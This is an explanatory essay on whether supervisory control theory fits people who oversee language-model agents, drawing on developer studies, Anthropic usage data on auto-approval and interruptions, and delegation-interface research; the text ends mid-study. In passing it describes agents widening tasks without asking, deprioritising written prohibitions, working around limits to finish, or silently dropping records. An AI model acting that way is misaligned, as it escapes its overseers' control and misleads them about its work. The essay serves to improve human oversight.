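# Whether agentic AI makes supervisory control theory apply again

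## What supervisory control is and why the question has come back

Supervisory control is an arrangement in which a person sets goals for an automated system, watches it carry them out, and intervenes when needed. Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), worked the idea out from the 1960s onward, at first for robot arms in space and under the sea, later for aircraft, power stations and factories. The person in this arrangement is the supervisor. She doesn't turn the valve or steer the arm. She delegates that work to a machine and answers for the result. (Control engineers also use the name "supervisory control theory" for the Ramadge-Wonham framework, a mathematical method for generating controllers that block unwanted events in discrete-event systems, which is a different subject.)

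Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and equipment fit together, have spent decades studying how well people supervise automation. Some of their findings are discouraging. For instance, people check automation less when it has usually been right, and they lose skills they no longer use. Little of this seemed relevant to chat assistants, which answer one message and then do nothing until the next. But language-model agents plan and act over many steps while the person does something else. If that person is a supervisor in Sheridan's sense, a lot of evidence about people in that role may already exist.

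### From the moon to the control room

Research on supervisory control began with the problem of communication delay. William Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) pointed out in *IEEE Spectrum* that operators could control existing manipulators in real time because the distances were short and the linkages often direct. An arm on the moon would receive its commands from earth after a delay, and the operator could not directly observe its surroundings. They proposed a computer-controlled remote unit that could make limited decisions under supervision from earth.

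Looking back about twenty years later in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, Sheridan explains that a delay of a few seconds makes control unstable if the forces on the remote arm travel back continuously to the hand that steers it. The operator reacts to something that is already over, and the reaction also takes effect late. Operators could avoid this by moving a little, stopping, and waiting for the picture to catch up, which is safe but very slow. Supervisory control avoids it by moving the quick corrections to the remote end, where there is no lag. Sheridan adds that it also helped when there was no delay, because an arm that is about to drop something needs a faster reaction than a distant person can give.

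A manipulator at MIT's Man-Machine Systems Laboratory in the 1970s illustrates the division of labour. To get a nut off a bolt, the operator placed the gripper on the nut, recorded that position, and entered a short program. The arm then gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled. If the pull met more than a set resistance, the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm went back, let go and turned again. If it met less, the nut was free and the program ended. The operator could press a stop button or take the controls at any point, but never had to decide how many turns the nut needed, because the program determined that from the force reading.

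Closing a loop means measuring the effect of an action and using the measurement to pick the next one. This idea is central to the formal definition of supervisory control in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council. In the strict sense, people exercise supervisory control when they set the initial conditions for a computer, adjust it now and then, and receive information from it, while the computer closes a control loop through sensors, effectors (the parts that act, such as a gripper) and the task environment. The broader sense also includes a computer that expands a short command into many detailed actions, or condenses a mass of data into a readable display, without acting on its own feedback. The person at the desk may not be able to tell which kind of computer she is using, since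 she sees everything through it either way.

The word "supervisory" comes from an analogy with managing people. A manager gives general directives, and her staff turn them into detailed actions and summarize the results for her. How involved she has to be depends on how intelligent the staff are. Sheridan later listed what the two parties communicate. The supervisor passes down goals, constraints, plans, contingencies, assumptions, suggestions and orders. The subordinate reports accomplishments, difficulties and concerns, and provides raw sensory data on request. Sheridan was writing about robots in space, though he noted that the subordinate need not be remote, and his list could serve today as advice on how to brief a coding agent. Sheridan and Hennessy also apply the concept to much simpler cases, such as an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button.

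### The five functions

Sheridan divides the supervisor's job into five functions: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. A nuclear power station is a good example because it has all five and the operators do not run the reactor by hand.

Planning means deciding what the computer should control automatically and when to shut down. Teaching, which Sheridan and Hennessy call instructing, means programming those decisions into the computer. The operators then monitor the automatic process, which usually behaves normally, and occasionally adjust a set point, the target value at which a controller holds a temperature or pressure. *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction*, a book chapter that likens supervisory control to working through a talented assistant, treats monitoring as the operator's primary task, on the grounds that she has to estimate the state of the system before she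 can decide whether to intervene.

Intervening means breaking into the automatic loop to stop one task and start another, handle an emergency by hand, or make repairs. In the stations that Sheridan and Hennessy describe, an electronic system responds to the most extreme abnormalities by inserting boron rods and injecting coolant at high pressure, and the operators take the follow-up actions. The operators handle less threatening failures entirely themselves. They therefore deal mostly with problems that are too unusual for routine control but too mild to trigger the safeguards. Learning, the last function, means using this experience to improve the next plan. The operators' log helps with this, and MIT OpenCourseWare's course notes on process control list keeping a log among the supervisor's tasks.

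The functions form loops. In the inner loop the supervisor intervenes and goes back to teaching: she stops the process, changes the instruction and lets it carry on. The outer loop is slower and runs from intervening through learning to planning, as when operators shut a unit down, work out what went wrong and plan the next start-up differently. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, a study of software developers who use agents, draw Sheridan's scheme with these two loops. Sheridan and Hennessy had a third, much quicker one inside monitoring itself, where the operator nudges a set point, looks at the effect and nudges it again. (They gave the name "inner loop" to that one. Here it means the return from intervening to teaching.)

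The list of five functions is not settled. Sheridan's short essay *Automation* lists six, with diagnosing the problem as a separate step before intervening. An unsigned summary of his 2021 handbook chapter, *Human Supervisory Control of Automation*, lists five and places planning and learning off-line, away from the running process.

Sheridan writes in the essay that there is no single model of supervisory control, only many models of its parts, and he compares the search for a single model to modelling "management". The 1983 workshop he chaired, which led to the 1984 report, reached much the same view. Supervisory control theory is therefore a description of a job and a collection of findings about its parts, rather than one set of equations that either fits agents or doesn't. Some of those findings could apply to agents even if others don't.

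### Agents, runs and a small firm's customer records

An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, choosing its own steps toward a goal a person has given it. Claude Code and Codex, which write software, are well-known examples. Park and colleagues write that such agents, given a description of a task, can plan an approach, explore the existing code, run commands and change several files.

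Suppose an office manager at a small firm is in charge of moving its customer records from an ageing database to a new system. If she has a chat assistant, she asks it how to export the records and tries what it suggests. When the new system rejects the file, she copies the error message into the chat and asks again. She carries out every step of the move herself. In the terms of the 1984 report, she is both the sensor and the effector, and the assistant fits the broad definition of supervisory control at best.

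With an agent, the manager grants access to both systems and types the goal. The model then requests an action, such as reading a table in the old database. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result as text, which the model uses to choose its next action. This cycle repeats until the agent stops. The whole sequence, starting from the instruction, is called a run, and it may contain hundreds of actions, whereas a chat turn contains one reply. When the new system rejects the file, the agent reads the error message, changes the date format, and tries again. The manager may never hear that there was a problem. As in the nut and bolt example, this meets the strict definition of supervisory control because the computer closes the loop.

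In the sessions that Park and colleagues reported in 2026, a coding task lasted about 40 minutes. That is not an upper limit on how long an agent can work alone, because the researchers asked for tasks of roughly that length and ended each session at about that point. The developers also sat at the screen and thought aloud throughout, and the 40 minutes include their time as well as the agent's. The sessions do show that, in 2026, a task long enough to need supervising could be an ordinary part of a developer's workday.

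All five functions have an obvious counterpart in the records job. The manager plans when she decides which customers to move, what counts as a duplicate, and how long to keep the old database alive. She teaches when she writes the instruction and sets what the agent may touch. During the run, she can monitor the agent by reading its messages or opening a few records in the new system. If she finds that it has merged two customers who share a surname and a street, she intervenes by stopping the run, adding a rule about merging, and starting it again, which is the inner loop. The outer loop comes later, when she has the firm's invoices to move and, having learned from the first run, decides to begin with fifty and check every one.

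### The argument, and an ambiguity in it

The case for returning to Sheridan's work is that agents put people in the supervisor's role, which the classical findings describe, so the findings apply to people who use agents.

The middle step of this argument is ambiguous, although the argument sounds almost trivial. To "describe that role" may mean to state facts about people or about the machines they were watching. Researchers rarely had to separate the two, because they studied the people and machines together.

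Some findings seem to be about people rather than the systems they supervise. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear station in Pennsylvania, the automation worked correctly, according to notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. The operators believed that the coolant level was too high, discounted the gauges that contradicted this, and overrode an emergency pump. People seek out information that confirms what they already believe, and there is no obvious reason they would do so less when supervising work on a customer database instead of a reactor. An office manager who is sure that the database move went well will probably open the records that look fine.

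Other statements in the same literature are about the computers of the time, which were less capable than today's. Sheridan's essay on automation, for example, lists language translation among the unfulfilled promises of artificial intelligence. Sheridan and Hennessy report the 1984 belief that in most complex technological processes a human supervisor is far better than any computer-based control system at handling nonroutine circumstances. Part of their reason is that engineers could not quantify the criteria for control or write down the equations for the system. An agent doesn't need those equations. It may well cope with a strange date format faster than the manager would, so advice to leave unusual cases to the person needs fresh evidence.

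Most findings probably depend on both people and the machine, which makes them awkward to apply to agents. For example, Sheridan and Hennessy say that an operator's behaviour follows from how trustworthy the system seems to her, whatever its actual trustworthiness. If it seems unreliable, she spends her time checking low-level functions, and past some point she would rather do the task herself. People's tendency to act on such impressions is a fact about people, but the source of the impression depends on the machine. In Sheridan's scheme, one computer deals with the supervisor and a separate one controls the task, whereas with an agent the same model commonly does the work and writes the account of it. A manager who reads "all records moved successfully" is judging the work by the agent's own fluent report. The old studies of trust may predict how she'll respond to a given impression, but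 not how accurate that impression will be.

Park and colleagues raise a related doubt about whether Sheridan's framework fits agents. They note that it was developed around systems that executed goals or instructions a person had specified, while agents have more freedom in deciding how to carry them out. Later findings about automation also rest on assumptions, including that someone can say in advance what the machine might do.

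The opening premise, that agents put people in the supervisor's role, also needs checking. Sheridan's five functions are activities, and a person can hold the supervisor's position without performing all of them. A manager who types the goal, goes to lunch and accepts whatever she finds afterwards may have performed only two.

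## Whether people who use agents are supervisors

Whether research on how well people watch machines applies to people who use agents depends on what they do while the agent works. If most of them leave it unwatched, like a manager who goes to lunch, the research may be sound and still apply to hardly any of them.

The best evidence is about software developers, who took up agents before other professions did. It consists of one study that observed developers at work, one that interviewed them, and several reports by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude Code, on how its customers behave.

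### Five functions, seven stages

Park and colleagues used Sheridan's scheme as the starting point for their 2026 study. They recruited 20 developers with at least three years of experience, and excluded one who couldn't use their regular agent during the session. The other 19 each brought a task from their own project, such as fixing order bugs in a trading system, moving a blog to a different database, or adding movement and dialogue for characters in a game. After the coding session, each developer spent about half an hour drawing a diagram of how they had supervised it, with arrows for the steps that repeat.

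Three of the researchers drafted a scheme from the first eight diagrams and the recordings, then checked it against each of the other 11 sessions. The final scheme had seven stages: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix and update assets.

Some of the differences from Sheridan's five functions are only in where one stage ends and the next begins. The developers wrote their plans in ordinary language and gave them to the agent unchanged, so planning included the first round of teaching. "I did planning, and the planning itself was the teaching," one of them said. Teaching is a separate stage only when the developer has found a fault and tells the agent what to change. Sometimes developers corrected the fault themselves, which the researchers call manual fix, often because this was quicker than explaining it. Together, teaching and manual fixing cover most of what Sheridan calls intervening.

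Learning has become an optional stage called "update assets", in which the developer records what they learned from a run in a file that can guide the agent next time. Unlike a power station operator's log, these notes are mainly for the agent to read.

The larger change is in monitoring, which the developers divided up. During a run, they either monitored the agent by following its messages and file changes, or left it alone and waited. Afterward, they reviewed the result by reading the code, running tests or trying out the new feature. Sheridan counted checking finished work as part of monitoring. One developer explained that it needs its own stage because a plan can't include everything the developer wants, so the agent guesses at the rest, and the guesses only become visible at the end.

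Waiting is the only stage with no counterpart in Sheridan's scheme. While they waited, some developers instructed another agent, and one mentioned watching YouTube. A control room operator also has long stretches with nothing to do, but she is still on watch and will hear an alarm, whereas a waiting developer has stopped watching, often on purpose.

The developers saw Sheridan's five functions just before they drew their diagrams. Park and colleagues told them they didn't have to follow the scheme, but acknowledge that it may have influenced them anyway. The resemblance between the diagrams and the scheme is therefore rather weak evidence that developers divide their work that way. The differences are better evidence. For example, some developers gave waiting its own place in their diagrams, although it has none in Sheridan's scheme.

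### What developers write to each other

Park and colleagues then applied the seven stages to Reddit discussions. They collected 41,757 posts from the summer of 2026 in three forums, two devoted to Claude Code and Codex and one to experienced developers generally. They removed posts with no comments and other unsuitable material, then used a language model to discard off-topic material and tag passages describing any of the seven stages. They kept the 102 threads with the most tagged passages, which contained 12,912 comments.

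Three researchers closely read 30 of those threads, chosen at random, and corrected the model's tags. This gave them 1,114 excerpts: 366 about reviewing, 230 about updating assets, 204 about planning, 127 about teaching, 74 about waiting, 73 about monitoring and 40 about manual fixes.

The 366 excerpts on reviewing and 73 on monitoring show at most that these developers had more to say about reviewing. They don't show that developers spent five times as long reviewing, because an excerpt is a passage somebody thought worth posting, and it may describe a habit of many months or a single afternoon. People write up a good method of reviewing code because it is useful to other readers, but there isn't much to write about an hour spent waiting. The researchers also chose threads that were rich in tagged passages, so their sample leans toward people who like to describe their methods.

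The counts also could not have shown that the scheme lacked a stage, because the researchers were looking for excerpts that fitted one of its seven stages. The threads do add detail about the job. Developers wrote about agents that widened the task without asking, code that worked but was badly written, and the effort of understanding a program they hadn't written. One periodically rewrote a risky piece of code without the agent "just to keep the map in my head". That developer's supervision includes work done to stay able to supervise, which no record of approvals or interruptions would show.

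### Little watching in the middle

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on hour-long interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025. All used agents for professional work at least weekly, and 12 did so daily. The researchers asked them what oversight meant to them, without defining it first.

Dhanorkar and colleagues found four forms of oversight. In what they call a priori control, the developer sets limits before delegating anything, for example by listing commands that the agent may never run. Co-planning means working out the approach with the agent, often by asking it for a plan and challenging parts of it. Real-time monitoring is watching the agent work and stopping it if necessary, and post hoc review is checking what it has produced. The interviewers had asked what people did before, during and after a run, which partly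 explains why the answers fall into those periods. Dhanorkar and colleagues acknowledge this, and present the four forms as a way of organizing the material. They add that the interviewees separated co-planning from monitoring without prompting.

In the interviews, as in the KAIST study, developers put effort into the beginning and end of a run and much less into the middle. They rarely monitored the agent in real time, and most never sought out its reasoning. When they did look, they usually only glanced. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that this was because the tasks were small. The developers had divided their work into pieces that the agent finished quickly, and looking at each result was enough.

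If people left agents alone because the tasks were short, the finding could be out of date, since agents now work for longer. But a year later, the KAIST developers also described leaving the agent alone during tasks of around 40 minutes, so short tasks are probably not the whole reason. People may find it hard to justify watching an agent when its appeal is that they can do something else while it works.

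The sample is weak because 12 of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The researchers tried to recruit more widely, but developers at other firms were bound by confidentiality agreements or reluctant to discuss their methods. The five interviewees from outside Microsoft reported similar experiences. Most of the interviewees also worked for well-funded companies where the cost of running an agent hardly mattered. People who pay for their own runs also have a financial reason to watch an agent, so they can stop it if it is wasting their money.

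The amount of supervision varied a good deal among the interviewees, even among those with the same job title. One read and approved every line of code that had to fit into a larger system, because colleagues would rely on that person to know exactly how it worked. Another, who built prototypes for demonstrations, was happy to let the agent "run wild". A third used an agent that a different team had set up and had no say in which model it ran on, so somebody else did part of the planning and teaching. An agent lets a person act as a supervisor, but how much of that role they fill depends a lot on the stakes and their employer.

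### Who decides, and for how long

Both studies rely on small numbers of people describing what they do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed a much larger sample of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and classified each as made by the person or by Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

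This is close to the division of labour in Sheridan's definition, but Claude made nearly a third of the planning decisions, whereas a power station's controller doesn't propose the station's purpose. The method shows who made the decisions, but it can't detect a person who reads along silently and finds nothing to object to.

Other records raise a more basic doubt about whether there is usually much to supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. A turn corresponds to a run, since it lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. In 45 seconds a person can hardly neglect an agent, let alone lose track of what it's doing.

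The longest runs were getting longer. The researchers found that the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and the new users had different habits. So at the start of 2026, people who were supervisors in the fullest sense accounted for a small part of the traffic. Their share of the consequences may be larger, because a long run leaves more time for an early mistake to spread.

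### From consent to exception

A supervisor can give an agent permission in two ways. Under management by consent, the agent acts only after the person approves. Under management by exception, it acts unless the person objects. In early 2026, a new user of Claude Code started with management by consent. By default, the software showed a permission prompt, a request to allow or refuse a single action, before it ran a command or modified a file. The user could switch to management by exception by turning on full auto-approval, which removed the prompts, and interrupting when she saw something she didn't like.

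In the February study, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change in how people supervise. A beginner approves each action in advance and so seldom needs to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong, which is a move from management by consent toward management by exception. On this reading, people continue to supervise as they gain experience, but in a more selective and less laborious way.

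That is plausible, but the same figures have other explanations. The default was to ask about everything, so anyone who changed the setting could only move toward fewer prompts, and part of the rise in auto-approval may be people eventually making that change. Some may have done so because they were tired of the prompts, not because they trusted the agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people click through so many prompts that they stop paying attention to them. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. And people who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to stay, so they may have differed from the average beginner from the start.

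The rise in interruptions is also smaller than it sounds. According to a heading in The Decoder's news article on the study, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, experienced users "don't intervene much more often". They may even intervene less relative to the amount of work the agent does. In Anthropic's later report on expertise, one instruction sets off about 5 actions when the user seems to be a novice at the task and about 12 when the user seems to be an expert. If new and long-standing users of Claude Code differ by as much, interruptions in 5% of turns would come to one per 100 actions for new users, and interruptions in 9% of turns would come to 0.75 per 100 for long-standing users. This is only an illustration, because being good at a task isn't the same as having used the tool for a long time, but it shows that the rate per turn can rise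 while the rate per action falls.

Not every interruption is supervision, either. In the February study, Claude sorted a large sample of them by cause. In 32% the person supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% the person already had enough help to carry on alone.

Management by exception works only if the person is in a position to notice the exception, and the office manager at lunch may not be. The averages don't show how closely each person watches. Some of the people who turned on auto-approval may watch closely and interrupt often, while others never look until the end. That mixture would produce the same 9% average as a population of moderately attentive supervisors. The company's researchers take the rise as a sign of "some form of active monitoring". That is probably right for some users, but we can't tell from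 the average how many.

All of this evidence comes from one company's customers, and the Claude Code data comes overwhelmingly from software work. The researchers point out that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test it and compare versions before they release anything. Someone whose agent drafts contracts or moves customer records may take longer to stop requiring consent for each action, or may have less reason to. Anthropic's customers also build their own agents on its models, but the researchers could see only single actions by those agents. They estimate that a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells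 the agent, and the researchers end the study by arguing against rules that would require people to approve every action.

Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that from 14 August new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in a mode where a separate program checks each action and blocks those it classes as dangerous. The company justified the change partly with an experiment in which paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands it showed them. In this mode, the program asks the person only in some cases, such as after it has blocked three actions in a row. Users who had chosen a different setting could keep it, but many beginners no longer go through the long period of approving actions that the February study recorded.

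This arrangement doesn't fit management by consent, since the action goes ahead without the person's approval, and it doesn't quite fit management by exception, since the program objects on her behalf. Other developers have built similar arrangements. One of the Reddit users in the KAIST study wrote a relay that passes messages between two agents, and that freezes and alerts its owner "if anything weird happens". *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026) describes a "manager agent" that delegates to helper agents, verifies their output and returns to the person "with only the decisions that must be made by a human". In classical management by exception, the supervisor has to recognize the exception herself. Here she depends on a program to recognize it, so she won't hear about a mistake that the program classifies as normal.

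People still manage some of the work by consent, though. Anthropic reports that users refuse 3% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude submits for approval. Part of the gap surely arises because most prompts concern routine commands and people often reject a plan just to improve it. Still, the gap suggests that a person may manage the plan by consent and individual actions by exception in the same run. That would also fit the two smaller studies, in which developers argued over the plan and then left the agent alone.

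### Teammate, manager or principal

People describe the user of an agent as its supervisor, its teammate, or a manager with staff, and an economist might call her a principal who has contracted the work out. These descriptions lead to different expectations about what the person does and what is likely to go wrong.

In teaming, the person and the machine share the work and adjust to each other. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) reports that Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) discuss teaming and supervisory control as two forms of human control over a system in operation. If the agent is a teammate, we should expect the person to do part of the task herself and both sides to take the initiative. We should also expect failures to come mainly from a lack of shared understanding, and better communication to help more than closer monitoring.

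People who use agents look more like supervisors than teammates, because they mostly don't share the execution. They made about a fifth of the execution decisions in Claude Code, and the developers in the KAIST study had a whole stage for doing something else, such as watching YouTube, while the agent worked. Some evidence does look like teaming. Developers plan with their agents, and in the February study, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer the person a choice between approaches. But a good subordinate asks questions too, and Sheridan's list of what a subordinate communicates includes difficulties and concerns, so sharing the execution is a better test of teaming.

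The manager is a closer comparison, since Sheridan took the word "supervisory" from the management of people. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe a new "developer-manager" for whom writing code is secondary to overseeing it. If people who use agents are like managers, they should delegate more as an agent builds a good record, and those who are good at managing staff should be good at directing agents. The rise in auto-approval is at least consistent with the first expectation. Anthropic's report on expertise contains weak evidence for the second. Among sessions that produced code, those of people in management occupations ended in verified success slightly more often than those of software engineers. The company's researchers suggest management skill as a possible reason. They also note that the user's own confirmation was part of the evidence for success, and managers may be more inclined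 to say when they have got what they wanted.

The comparison with staff fails on memory and responsibility. A competent employee who merges two customers by mistake will remember being corrected. An agent may start its next run with no trace of the correction unless someone has written it down, which is why the KAIST developers needed a stage for updating files. An employee can also answer for her own work, whereas a person who delegates work to an agent has to answer for all of it. A manager who usually relies on her staff's professional pride would therefore be making a mistake if she managed an agent the same way.

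In economics, a principal is someone who engages another party, called the agent, to act for her when that party knows more about the work than she does and may not share her interests. She can't observe the agent's effort, so she concentrates on the terms of the contract and on checking what she receives. The theory predicts that she will plan and review a great deal, watch very little, and not rely on the agent's own account of the job. The first two predictions fit the developers well. One Reddit user in the KAIST study writes a "change contract" that states which files the AI agent may alter, the expected behaviour, and what the AI agent must not touch.

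The third comparison, with a principal who hires a contractor, fits less well. Several of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated the agent's plan as a faithful picture of what it had done, but a careful principal would trust a contractor's paperwork less than that. The economist's usual remedies don't transfer either. A principal can pay by results or take her business elsewhere, which gives a contractor who wants the next job a reason to do this one well. The office manager can switch to another product, but threatening to switch won't make the agent more careful tonight. She can still use two of the principal's tools, setting the terms and inspecting the work.

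Manheim and Homewood draw a distinction that applies across all these descriptions. They reserve "control" for measures that operate before or during the work and aim to prevent failures. "Oversight" covers review after the event, along with policy and governance, and aims to detect failures, correct them or give people reasons to avoid future ones. (They use "supervision" for both together, which is broader than Sheridan's use.) They criticize Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo for considering only control, on the grounds that a person often can't supervise a system in real time. The developers' practice partly supports this criticism. Someone who sets the limits, waits and then reviews has exercised control at the start and oversight at the end, but has not monitored the work in between, as Sheridan's operator would have done.

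The gap is more serious when a review comes too late to prevent harm. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automatic production line with a human inspector at the end. She controls what leaves the factory if she and the line are treated as one system, but only oversees what has already been made if the line is treated as a system by itself. A developer who reads an agent's code before releasing it is in the same position as the inspector, and any mistake she catches won't harm anyone else. This is probably a large part of why developers can wait to review an agent's work.

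The office manager has the same protection as long as the old database is intact and nobody uses the new one. She loses it if the agent can act on the outside world during the run. In the February study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions taken by its customers' agents were irreversible, and gave sending an email to a customer as an example. If the agent merges the wrong customers' records and then writes to every customer to confirm their address, the letters will have gone out before the manager reviews its work after lunch, however careful her review is.

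## Setting the goal and instructing the agent

If a manager gives an agent an instruction in the morning and it writes to every customer before she returns from lunch, her last chance to prevent this was when she wrote the instruction. That instruction had to cover two of Sheridan's functions, planning and teaching.

In classical supervisory control, planning and teaching are separate steps. The supervisor plans by choosing a goal and a strategy that suit the machine's abilities, then teaches by translating the strategy into commands from a fixed repertoire. For the MIT arm that took nuts off bolts, the plan was simple, but the operator had to build it out of movements the arm could make and a force it could measure. Although this was tedious, it helped her find gaps in her plan before the arm moved. For example, she couldn't finish the program until she had decided how much resistance meant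 that the nut was still on the bolt.

### Calling a play

The most developed classical attempt to make teaching less tedious is the delegation interface, which lets a supervisor hand over a task in as much or as little detail as she likes. Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, argue that this requires a shared hierarchical task model, in which the supervisor and the machine use the same breakdown of each task into smaller ones. They modelled their design on a sports team's playbook. A coach can call a play by name without explaining it because the players have already learned it, and they still decide for themselves when to dodge and whom to block.

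Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes a prototype for planning the missions of unmanned combat aircraft. The mission leader first picks a play, such as "Airfield Denial", from a menu. In the software's stored description of this play, the aircraft fly in, attack and fly out, and may also suppress the air defences. The leader has to supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. She can then press "Finish Plan" and leave the rest to an automatic planner. A workable plan for several aircraft can take as few as five selections.

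If she wants more control, she opens the play and constrains its parts. She can choose particular aircraft, have them fly in formation or dispersed, or limit their altitude at takeoff. If her choices are incompatible, for example because the target is too far for the fuel on board, the planner reports that it can't produce a viable plan.

Miller distinguishes five ways to delegate, which a supervisor can combine. She can state a goal, give a full or partial plan, name things to avoid, name things that must be included (he calls these stipulations), or set a policy, which ranks outcomes by how good or bad they are. A subordinate should reach a goal by any available means but follow a plan whatever the outcome. A subordinate who can't comply with an instruction of any of the first four types has to report that. The prototype handled only plans and stipulations. Miller's example of policy is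 a separate system that shares out battlefield communications capacity according to a commander's priorities.

The supervisor also decides how much authority to hand over. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) sets out seven levels, from full authority to none. Requiring approval of a plan comes in the middle. The level can vary within one job, so a drone might need approval for how it gets airborne but not for its route.

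Miller (2014) points out in *Trust and Delegation* that calling a play is very quick, adding instructions takes longer, and negotiating a plan takes longer still, although the supervisor then has a better idea of what will happen. Instructions can't be both efficient and exhaustive, so people leave most things unsaid and rely on what Miller calls a "backplane" of shared rules and priorities. For example, a football captain doesn't have to tell his players not to shoot their opponents. In 2014, machines had little of this background knowledge apart from what engineers had built in, such as a drone's default of returning to a set point when it loses the control signal. Miller also warns that a supervisor can misjudge what is in the backplane, and then the machine's behaviour will surprise her.

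### When the plan is the instruction

Language-model agents remove some of the playbook's limits. The office manager can ask for work that no engineer has written a play for. She can also state a goal or a prohibition in one sentence, whereas Miller's prototype supported neither. The agent has probably learned much of the backplane from its training text, so she doesn't need to tell it to keep customers' phone numbers off the firm's website.

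But she loses the checks that came with the fixed repertoire. When the mission leader selects "Airfield Denial", the software soon prompts for a target. An agent can start moving customer records without being told what counts as a duplicate, and it will use its own definition. Park and colleagues observed developers who gave the agent a plan as its first instruction. These developers often discovered such guesses only in the result. One said that most corrections were necessary "because I didn't communicate something".

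Miller requires a delegation language to be easy to use and shared by both sides. English is easy to use, but the manager and the agent may use the same words with different models of the task. To the manager, a duplicate is a second entry for the same person, but the agent may treat any two entries with the same surname and address as duplicates, and her instruction would not reveal the difference.

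Prohibitions also become less dependable. Miller envisaged a planner that would only create plans that avoid the forbidden action, but an agent receives a prohibition as more text to take into account. Park and colleagues quote a developer on Reddit who complains that written guidance can be "quietly deprioritised once context fills up" (the context is the text the model is working from). The developer prefers a hook, a small program that runs automatically at a fixed point in the agent's work. The manager could similarly restrict the agent's access rights. If the agent's account can only read the old database, the agent can't use that account to delete anything there, however it interprets her instructions.

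### What a short instruction leaves open

Suppose the manager types, "Move our customer records from the old database to the new system and clean up the duplicates." A colleague who had worked at the firm for years might need nothing more. But the instruction doesn't specify which customers to move, what counts as a duplicate, which address to keep when two records merge, or what to do with notes that have no field in the new system. It also doesn't specify whether the agent may tidy up the old database or ask customers to confirm their details, or how to check that the job is complete. The agent may make all these choices sensibly, but the manager might never learn that it made them.

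She can close the most dangerous gaps with a few additions.

| Added to the instruction | Kind of delegation | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Move only customers who have ordered since January 2023. Leave the invoices alone. | Stipulation and prohibition | The agent widens the task or fills the new system with dead accounts. |
| Merge two records only if the name and email address both match. List other likely pairs for me. | Stipulation | Two relatives at one address become one customer. |
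| Do not change the old database. Do not contact any customers. | Prohibition | The firm loses its fallback copy, or letters go out that nobody can recall. |
| You have finished when every old record is on one of three lists: moved, merged or left out. | Goal | The agent stops early or silently drops records that caused errors. |
| In cases I haven't covered, keep the information. A duplicate costs us less than a lost customer. | Policy | A wrong guess in an unforeseen case destroys data. |
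| If you can't do the job within these limits, stop and tell me. | Duty to report | The agent works around a limit in order to finish. |

An agent can pass the completion test and still do the job badly. Suppose the old database holds 4,000 records, and the agent lists 2,900 as moved, 60 as merged and 1,040 as left out, which adds up to 4,000. If it had also wrongly merged a mother with her daughter, the lists would contain 2,899, 61 and 1,040 records, which still adds up to 4,000. The test catches missing records, but the manager has to look at the merged pairs to catch bad merges.

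Developers make similar additions. One Reddit user in the study by Park and colleagues writes a one-line definition of done, requiring that a given test passes and nothing outside a given file changes. Others look for gaps before the run by having the agent interview them about the task or having a second model criticize the agent's plan. Some also worry that an agent will lose track of the plan during a long run, so they use a tool that repeats the goal with every prompt.

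The manager could also ask the agent to list its assumptions before it starts. It would then ask her about some things it would otherwise have guessed, though answering takes her time too. Her instructions would still have gaps, and if she tried to foresee every case, she would end up doing something close to programming, which delegation was supposed to spare her.

### Whether it helps to approve the plan

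An agent can also write the plan itself and wait for approval. That should let the manager catch a wrong guess while it is still easy to correct. But a neat plan might persuade her that everything is under control when it isn't.

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested what happens when people get involved in planning. They recruited 347 people online and analyzed 248, excluding those who failed attention checks or produced mostly poor plans. Each participant worked through six simulated errands, such as paying a credit card bill, with an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, a much weaker model than today's. The agent's initial plan was flawed for three of the errands. The participants were split into four groups, which differed in whether they could edit the agent's plan and whether they could correct individual actions during the run.

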